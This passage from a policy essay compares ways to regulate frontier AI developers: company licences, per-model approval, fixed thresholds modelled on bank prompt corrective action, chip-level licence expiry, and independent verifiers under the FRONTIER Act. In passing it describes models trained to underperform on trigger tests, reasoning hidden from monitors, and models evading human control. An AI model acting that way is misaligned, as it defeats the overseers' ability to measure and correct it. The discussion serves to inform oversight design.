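Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also supports approval for each model. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that frontier models should undergo technical testing, as aircraft do, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. He set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026).

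Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes rules that would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, the risk of losing control of it and its effects on national security. Regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, an arrangement that resembles bank supervision.

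Amodei would also have an agency set capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless it had improved its safety measures to match. He proposed no specific values, so how strict the rule would be depends almost entirely on the agency.

The remaining principle is a speed limit on using models to help build better ones, which developers already do. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of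 its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait may slow progress by less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in an earlier essay, hoped slowing down might gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimated the effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The estimate comes from a single forecasting model of a very uncertain process, but this explanation does not depend on the exact numbers.

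Even so, a wait could help a regulator that approves models individually, because testers would have two or three months to examine a model before developers used it to help build its successor. If testers found a hidden fault in that time, they would not also have to worry that the next model had inherited it.

Critics doubt that Anthropic would support such a law in practice. In a social media post reproduced by Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI praised the essay but wrote that people should judge the company by its actions. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would stop the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. This is a good reason to distrust the company's promises, though the proposals could still be sound.

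### Changes that nobody can list in advance

A change control plan works for tumour software because its maker knows roughly what it will change next, which frontier developers often do not. Salvador notes that some abilities have appeared in models suddenly and without warning, and a developer cannot describe an ability in its plan before discovering it. A plan that listed only "better at programming" would cover both a model that repairs software and one that breaks into banks' computer systems.

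Some important changes leave the model untouched. A developer can let it work for days instead of minutes, or connect it to a company's servers. Legal definitions based on training compute would miss these changes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this total includes operations used in any later substantial modification, so a developer could not avoid the law by training a smaller model and then retraining it heavily. But connecting a model to new tools requires no training, so it would add nothing to the total.

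Other bills also rely on the idea of a substantial modification. The draft Great American AI Act would require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deployed a substantially modified model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A report is a light burden, so an overly broad definition may not matter much there, but it matters a great deal when the developer needs approval. If minor updates count, the regulator will have hundreds of them to review, and an urgent safety fix may have to wait behind them. But if minor updates are exempt, a developer could make twenty small changes that together amount to a new model without ever needing another approval.

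A better solution may be to define the approved range by results, as British law does for self-driving vehicles. The regulator would set limits on what any version of the model could do. The developer could then alter the model however it liked, as long as it repeated the same tests after each change and the results stayed within the limits. Amodei's capability thresholds and the conditions on Salvador's deployment card could both work this way.

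Approving each model would require regulators to measure abilities rather than predict changes, and some researchers think measuring them is just as hard. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing and risk reports but worries that companies could satisfy them on paper. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping another as its real policy.

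The objection is weaker for some dangers than for others. Testers can find out whether a model can hack by giving it real software on a closed network and counting the flaws it exploits. It is much harder to test whether a model would resist human control in a situation nobody has yet thought of. Even the hacking test is more informative when the model succeeds, because a failure may only mean the testers did not find the right way to ask. An approval based on a model's inability to do something should therefore end as soon as anyone shows that the model can do it.

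### The model in May

In the running example, a system of model approvals would give the developer an approval for its January model only. Withdrawing that approval would not affect the stronger model that the developer was using internally by May.

If the law required approval only before release, the developer could keep using the May model internally without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft to Schiff's, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. Under Salvador's scheme, the developer would have needed authorisation before it started training the new model, and the regulator might have seen the hacking ability develop during training. However, if the developer had made the May model by giving the January one a small amount of further training, it might have stayed below the compute threshold and avoided the process.

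A limit based on results would deal with this better. Suppose the January approval had set a maximum share of hacking tests that any later version could succeed in. The May model would exceed it, and the developer would have to stop using the model or apply for a new approval. The limit would apply however the model had become so good at hacking, and whether or not anyone had expected it. But someone would still have to run the tests on a model that only the developer knew about.

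Amodei's proposals would require a risk assessment before internal use and let the regulator block that use. The waiting period alone would stop the May model from helping to build its successor until July or August, but staff could still use the model for other work, including searching for flaws in other companies' software.

Under model approval, the regulator would have to decide whether the May model was safe enough to use, a decision that a company licence leaves to the company's managers. The regulator would also have to decide quickly. If each review took 90 days and the developer produced a new version every month, three more versions would be waiting when the first review ended.

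## The case for fixed limits, automatic consequences and licences that expire

Company licences and model approvals both rely on officials, who may not act in time. The evidence against a developer is rarely complete, its lawyers will ask for more time, and people will blame the regulator if it stops a profitable product by mistake. Supporters of fixed limits would therefore remove some decisions from officials. The law would set a number or a date in advance, and a known consequence would follow automatically when a developer reached it.

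American banking provides good evidence that officials delay. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to deal with banks informally. GAO thought they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures, although regulators may have chosen those measures for banks that differed in other ways. GAO recommended "tripwires" that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specified unsafe practices.

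### Rules and standards

A law can set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or official works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply and makes it harder for people to know what they may do. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that happens often, because lawmakers do the work once and the result is used many times. By that reasoning, a law for a handful of frontier developers should be a standard. Supporters of fixed limits still favour rules, because a rule leaves an official less room to postpone a decision or give in to lobbying.

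### Prompt corrective action

Congress adopted a system of this kind for banks, known as prompt corrective action, in 1991 after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations. Section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital and to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits.

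The law sets out several measures of a bank's capital. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and total capital adds items such as reserves for bad loans. Regulators compare both with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all the bank's assets, whatever their risk. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the ratios that applied then, and regulators have since raised some of them.

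| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

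A bank must meet all three ratios to be in one of the top two categories.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, which count as $800 million after risk-weighting. It has $76 million of Tier 1 capital, all of it tangible equity, and $8 million of reserves. Its total capital is therefore $84 million, or 10.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and it is well capitalised. Then its property loans start to go bad, and each dollar it loses reduces both its Tier 1 capital and its assets by a dollar.

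- After $16 million of losses, total capital is 8.7 percent and the bank is adequately capitalised. It now needs a waiver from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take brokered deposits, which middlemen move between banks in search of the best interest rate.
- After $30 million, total capital is 7.0 percent and the bank is undercapitalised. It must produce a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth. It may not pay dividends, and it needs approval to open a branch, buy another company or enter a new line of business.
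- After $45 million, total capital is 5.2 percent and the bank is significantly undercapitalised. The regulator must impose at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or merge, capping the interest it pays or having it dismiss managers. Senior executives may not receive bonuses without the regulator's permission.
- After $58 million, the bank has $18 million of equity and $942 million of assets, a ratio of 1.9 percent. It is critically undercapitalised, and the regulator generally has 90 days to close it. The regulator may take another course only if the FDIC agrees that this would better protect the insurance fund.

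The bank has gone from the top category to the bottom by losing less than 6 percent of its original assets.

The system leaves some room for judgement. A regulator that finds a bank is operating unsafely can treat it as if it were in a lower category, after giving it notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The regulator can therefore be stricter than the numerical limits require, but has much less freedom to be lenient.

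### What happened after 2007

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of these rules. GAO followed 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period 270 had failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open with neither problem.

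Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of the three categories. The median loss to the fund was 29.1 percent of assets for these banks and 27.7 percent for those that had gone through prompt corrective action. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition before they failed, the process seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance.

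This comparison may understate the benefits, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and some may have survived for that reason. Officials also valued the 90-day limit because it gave possible buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids, and because it helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to keep them open.

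The main weakness was that capital falls late. Borrowers stop paying first, and the bank's capital shrinks only when the bank recognises the loss in its accounts. At the end of 2007, overdue and other nonperforming loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0 percent at healthy ones. The bank in the example could have had $32 million of such loans while still reporting 10.5 percent capital. Once capital did fall, there was little time left. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised on its last annual figures before it collapsed in March 2023.

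The regulators had often noticed the trouble much earlier. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for 631 days. Yet in many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or the automatic rules applied. Officials often did not use their discretion to act on early warnings, and the rule that forced them to act relied on a late one. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) also found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately, but that the rules were inherently limited by their reliance on capital.

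GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. It built a statistical model from several such indicators and applied it to figures from early 2008. For banks that later failed without triggering the capital rules, the model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but if the estimate was right, four in five banks with such a score would survive the year, and a law that closed them all would do a lot of unnecessary damage. An early trigger therefore needs a mild consequence, such as an inspection or a limit on growth, with harsher ones reserved for later and more certain signs.

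### Licences that expire

Lawmakers can also make licences end on a fixed date unless the holder applies again and shows that it still meets the criteria. To revoke a licence, the regulator must show that the holder is unfit, and delay usually helps the holder, as it helped Compensate Yourself. When a licence expires, the holder becomes an applicant again, like Ashraf Wealth Management, which had to prove its fitness and had no permission while it waited.

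Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed renewable charters for AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every 10 years. A company chartered in late 2016, the year before Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, would only now be facing its first renewal. The proposal partly makes up for the long gap between renewals by requiring executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.

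American law weakens expiry dates. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the Administrative Procedure Act generally keeps the licence in force until the agency decides. Unless Congress made an exception for AI developers, a slow regulator would again help the holder.

A deadline can also bind the regulator, and missing it can automatically benefit the developer. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model if the government did not finish in time.

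### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a way to build expiry into the chips that developers use to train and run models. The chips would work only while they held a valid cryptographic licence, a coded message that only the issuer could produce. They suggest that governments might want such a system if the risks from AI became serious enough, or for chips in the hands of less trusted companies and countries.

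Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could block any computation above a certain size that lacked a current licence. It could also require a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

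A regulator that controlled the licences could stop a developer by not renewing them. This would not require the developer's cooperation, so it would be especially useful against a company willing to ignore an order. But somebody would still have to make the decision that the processor enforced. The processor could count the operations in a training run, but it could not show whether the managers were honest or the security staff competent.

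The design is also far from ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions may have to compromise on security, and the seal would ultimately have to withstand attacks by governments. Developers would also keep their existing chips, which lack the mechanism. And whoever controlled the renewals could shut down a company without a hearing. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together.

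### The SAFE AI Act

Of the AI bills before Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the pace of development. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. For example, a new model might be allowed to succeed at no more than twice as many of a set of difficult tasks as the model it replaces. CAISI could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

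The draft lets CAISI impose limits, but CAISI would still have to decide to do so. Under the quoted wording, the companies would also specify the bounds. Developers could therefore lobby over whether to set a limit and how high it should be, though they would have less to argue about once it was in place.

Limits on inputs are easier to check than limits on capabilities. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's government has recommended giving the state authority to cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. An auditor could check compliance against the company's data centre records. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so progress could speed up even if a company stayed under the cap.

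The timing of the SAFE AI Act is a bigger problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Wiblin cites evidence that by the summer of 2027 AI may be able to do essentially all the work of developing its successors. In her office's statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but somebody has to judge when a model does. For its first year and a half, the law would therefore depend mainly on the kind of official discretion that supporters of fixed limits distrust.

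### Managing to the number

When crossing a threshold has consequences, companies try to avoid crossing it, and they may do so without becoming any safer. Charles Plosser, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, warned in a passage reproduced as *Prompt Corrective Action* (2010) that heavy-handed rules on what financial institutions can do may lead them to find ways around the rules and push activity into the unregulated sector. A bank can avoid recording a loss by giving a struggling borrower more time, and an AI developer can train a model to do badly on the test that would trigger a limit. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against such training a very difficult open problem.

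Supporters can reply that the law is meant to make firms work to meet the required number, provided that number measures the right thing. A bank that sells new shares to keep its capital above 10 percent is safer as a result. If the number is a poor measure, lawmakers can choose a better one. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) favours a "nonperforming asset coverage ratio" as an early warning for banks. Lawmakers can also use several numbers at once, as the capital rules do, because several are harder to manipulate than one.

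The reply is stronger for banks than for AI. Accountants can largely agree on whether a loan is overdue, but there is no comparable agreement on how to measure a model's ability to deceive people or escape control. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about a proposed federal framework, saying that its most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A limit on a badly measured ability could also go out of date before the law took effect. Fixed limits are more promising for things an inspector can count, such as the computing power a company uses, the number of employees who can copy a model's weights, or the days since an outsider last tested its security. The regulator could keep a power to be stricter than the limits require, as bank regulators do.

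### The May model and the July deadline

Suppose the developer's January licence lasts six months and includes a scale like the one for banks. The developer must run a standard set of hacking tests on its best model every month. If the model passes 20 percent of them, the developer must report it. At 40 percent, only named staff may use the model, and they may not use it to help build its successor. At 60 percent, the developer must switch it off within a day.

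The January model passes 10 percent of the tests and the May model passes 45 percent. The restrictions on staff and research would apply as soon as the developer had the result. The developer could not delay them by asking for a meeting, and the regulator would not first have to decide whether the company was still fit or the model was safe.

This works only because the law's limits happened to cover hacking. If they had covered only training compute and biology, the May model might have met all of them. The developer would also be testing its own model, so it would be tempted to report favourable results, as a bank is tempted to overvalue its own bad loans.

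The licence would expire in July anyway. To renew it, the developer would have to show that its security and staff were adequate for all its models, including the May one, which it would have been using for about two months. One-month licences would shorten the time a model could be used before this check, but the regulator would then have to decide twelve renewals a year for each developer and might soon approve them with little scrutiny.

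## The case for licensing independent verifiers instead of developers

A regulator that renews every developer's licence each month needs staff who understand the newest models, and AI companies pay those people much more than a government can. Some supporters of regulation therefore want the government to license private organisations to judge developers, instead of judging them itself. The government would concentrate on checking that these organisations do it well. The verifier, not the developer, would then hold the licence that depends on a continuing fitness test.

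### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Every AI company must buy the services of a government-licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.

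The private regulators compete for clients, so each has a reason to find methods that cost less or work better than its rivals'. They could also win clients by being lenient, so the government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the required outcome and revokes the regulator's licence if they do not. A private organisation can also replace an outdated test in a week, while a government agency may need months to change a rule. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, wants competing verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes.

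The theory works best where the government can count outcomes. If restaurants inspected by one private regulator poisoned twice as many customers as those inspected by another, officials would know something was wrong without having to understand the first regulator's methods. AI catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. Until one happened, officials could not use clients' outcomes to tell a lenient verifier from a strict one.

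The government could also test the verifiers by having two of them assess the same model, or by giving each a model with a deliberately hidden fault to see which ones find it. Officials would need some expertise to do this, but much less than they would need to examine every developer continuously.

### California's SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed an early version of this system in 2025. Under his bill, SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's designation if it lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

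The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025. Its main weakness was that a developer could look for the most lenient certifier and then use the certificate as a defence against claims by people its models had harmed.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought the idea to Congress. They first published a 269-page draft on many aspects of AI, then split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In July 2026 they introduced the part on catastrophic risk separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

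The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make each "very large" frontier developer hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework, management and monitoring keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including the risk from models the developer uses only internally.

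The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is acceptable if the company's precautions ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

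A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the independent verification organisations. An applicant would submit a plan explaining how it will test developers' precautions, get problems corrected and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

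Developers would face no such test. A large developer would need a current disclosure statement, listing its owners and contact details, before it could build or operate a frontier model. But any company could meet this requirement by filing a form and paying a fee.

Section 3(c)(2)(C) lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
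- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.
- New technology "renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for verifying that developers keep the risk acceptable.
- The IVO fails to meet its other duties, such as reporting on each client at least every six months.

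When a verified model fails, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer did not carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

### Losing a licence without doing anything wrong

An IVO whose methods have become obsolete has no such defence. Suppose it looks for signs of deception by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a developer then builds a model that does most of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. The IVO has followed its plan, stayed independent and filed every report on time, and none of the models it passed has caused harm. But its main test no longer reveals much, so it is no longer fit to verify that developer. It is like the financial advice firm whose only qualified adviser dies.

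The Under Secretary would decide whether methods had become obsolete, with advice from panels of experts on particular risks. The bill does not set a standard of proof and leaves most of the procedure to regulations, which would be due within 180 days of its passage.

Evidence that an IVO's methods were obsolete could come from developers, who would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or from a new assessment that the Under Secretary ordered to see whether it reproduced the IVO's findings. The clearest evidence would be a model that passed the IVO's tests and then did what they had suggested it could not do, but by then the harm might already have happened. To identify an obsolete method before it failed, the Under Secretary would need people who understood it about as well as the IVO did.

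Supporters can plausibly reply that a part-time panel of outside experts could judge a few testing methods, even if the government could never hire enough staff to examine every developer. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to review the methods on any schedule. The Under Secretary is required to revoke only after making the finding, and an official who does not want to revoke can avoid making it.

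There would often be a good reason not to revoke an IVO's licence when its tests become obsolete. IVOs would learn from the same research and probably use similar tests, so a new kind of model could make all their methods obsolete at once. Revoking every licence would then leave nobody to assess the developers. A deadline for replacing the test would be more useful. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action, and these could include such a deadline.

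### Developers that lose their verifier

The bill has no rule for developers whose IVO loses its licence. Their models could stay on the market, because the IVO's reports are not approvals. But a very large developer without a licensed IVO could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill gives it no set period to find a new IVO. The old reports would not automatically lapse, even if the IVO had used a worthless test. The Under Secretary would have to order new assessments.

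Under EU medical device law, when a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it properly issued can stay valid for nine months. For that to happen, a national authority must confirm that the devices have no safety problem, and another notified body must take responsibility for them and agree to assess them within a year. The FRONTIER Act could include a similar rule, with a shorter period because AI models change faster than medical devices.

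Such a rule works only if another verifier can take on the work. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after the collapse of its client Enron, more than 2,000 companies had to find another auditor. They could do so because four other large firms remained. If two or three IVOs served all the frontier developers and one lost its licence, the others might not have enough qualified staff to replace it.

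### When the verifier finds a danger

An IVO can recommend changes but cannot order them. Within 14 days of receiving a regular report, the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether it thinks this is enough. A developer that gave an honest but inadequate answer would not break this rule, though it would have to publish the IVO's report with sensitive details removed.

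ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill lets companies decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a risky model outweigh the dangers. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies correct problems early.

Section 8 gives the government its main power to intervene. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could do so before hearing from the developer if the danger was too urgent to wait. The provisional order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the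 Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

These orders could be narrow, for example allowing only certain staff to use a model. They would normally also cover later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid an order by copying its abilities into a new model. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

"Imminent" may be less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary might therefore be able to act when a serious risk already exists, even if nobody expects an immediate disaster. A cautious Secretary could still wait for stronger evidence. In effect, the position leaves the most urgent decisions to a government official and relies on the IVOs to warn that official in time.

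### The revised bill

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The revision would let states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revision would also require developers to report more safety incidents. Developers would face new disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

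The change on state laws addresses one of ARI's strongest criticisms, that the July bill would override those laws immediately while a market of IVOs would take years to develop. If the July bill had become law in January 2027, the rules for licensing IVOs would have been due that summer. Developers would then have had a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so some might not have had one until the second half of 2028. Under the revised version, stronger state laws would at least apply in the meantime.

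As of 4 December, the revised bill still relied on IVOs and set no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte had not formally joined the bill, so Trahan had lost her Republican partner for now. She may need him less in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

### The deadline of 31 December

Some developers are due to hire outside auditors before Congress acts. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: the company's monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three.

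In early December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody licenses the auditors, so no official could disqualify a bad one. The deadline may still matter, because it could give auditors experience with frontier models before any law requires them to have it.

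It also shows that a verifier may have to satisfy government officials as well as its clients. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the work, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An official with that view could use a finding that a verifier's methods were obsolete to remove it because he disliked its conclusions. A verifier therefore needs protection from political pressure as well as from pressure by its clients.

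### Verifiers chosen by their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and hire their own IVOs, just as bond issuers choose and pay credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could show a planned mortgage investment to several agencies and hire whichever offered the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also misjudged the housing market, so the conflict of interest explains only part of that failure.

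An AI verifier could depend even more on each client. If five developers qualified as very large and three IVOs shared them, each IVO would have only one or two clients, and losing one would cost it half or all of its income from this work.

A verifier can also fail because of what it does not examine, as a French breast implant scandal shows. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which certified its quality system for more than a decade. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check a manufacturer's business records, unless there were signs that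 something was wrong. EU law now requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

The House bill would avoid part of this problem by giving IVOs access to a developer's staff, systems and uncensored records on request. If the developer restricted that access, the IVO would have to describe the restriction in its report. Access is less useful if the developer never kept the records, and Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

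The best evidence on how to reduce conflicts of interest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They studied 473 industrial plants that had to have private auditors measure their pollution. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

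The auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

A government could assign independent verifiers to developers in the same way and pay the verifiers from a common fund. Repeating their measurements would be harder than it was for factory smoke, because people disagree about how to test a model for deception. Companies would probably also resist losing their choice of verifier. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to some investments, but the final law only required a study of the idea.

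The FRONTIER Act does not go as far as the Gujarat experiment. It would require rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding, but developers would still choose their IVOs. It would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. With it, however, the main incentive for IVOs to stay honest would be the threat of losing their licence.

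### The verifier's report in May

In the running example, suppose an IVO reported in January that the developer was keeping risk acceptable. On 10 May, the IVO concludes that this is no longer true, because the developer is internally using a model that can break into other people's software.

The IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the developer tells the IVO by 24 May how it plans to respond, and the IVO gives its opinion by 31 May. The Under Secretary receives the response and the opinion by 7 June. The developer can use the model throughout these four weeks unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order. If the IVO thinks the risk is imminent, it must refer the model to the Secretary by 13 May, and the Secretary could limit it to a few named staff that day.

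The IVO might also discover that the May model passes every hacking test it has, and so be unable to tell how far the model's abilities exceed its hardest test. If the Under Secretary found the IVO's methods obsolete, the IVO would lose its licence, and the developer would have to find a new verifier just as its model became dangerous.

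## The case against a revocable licence

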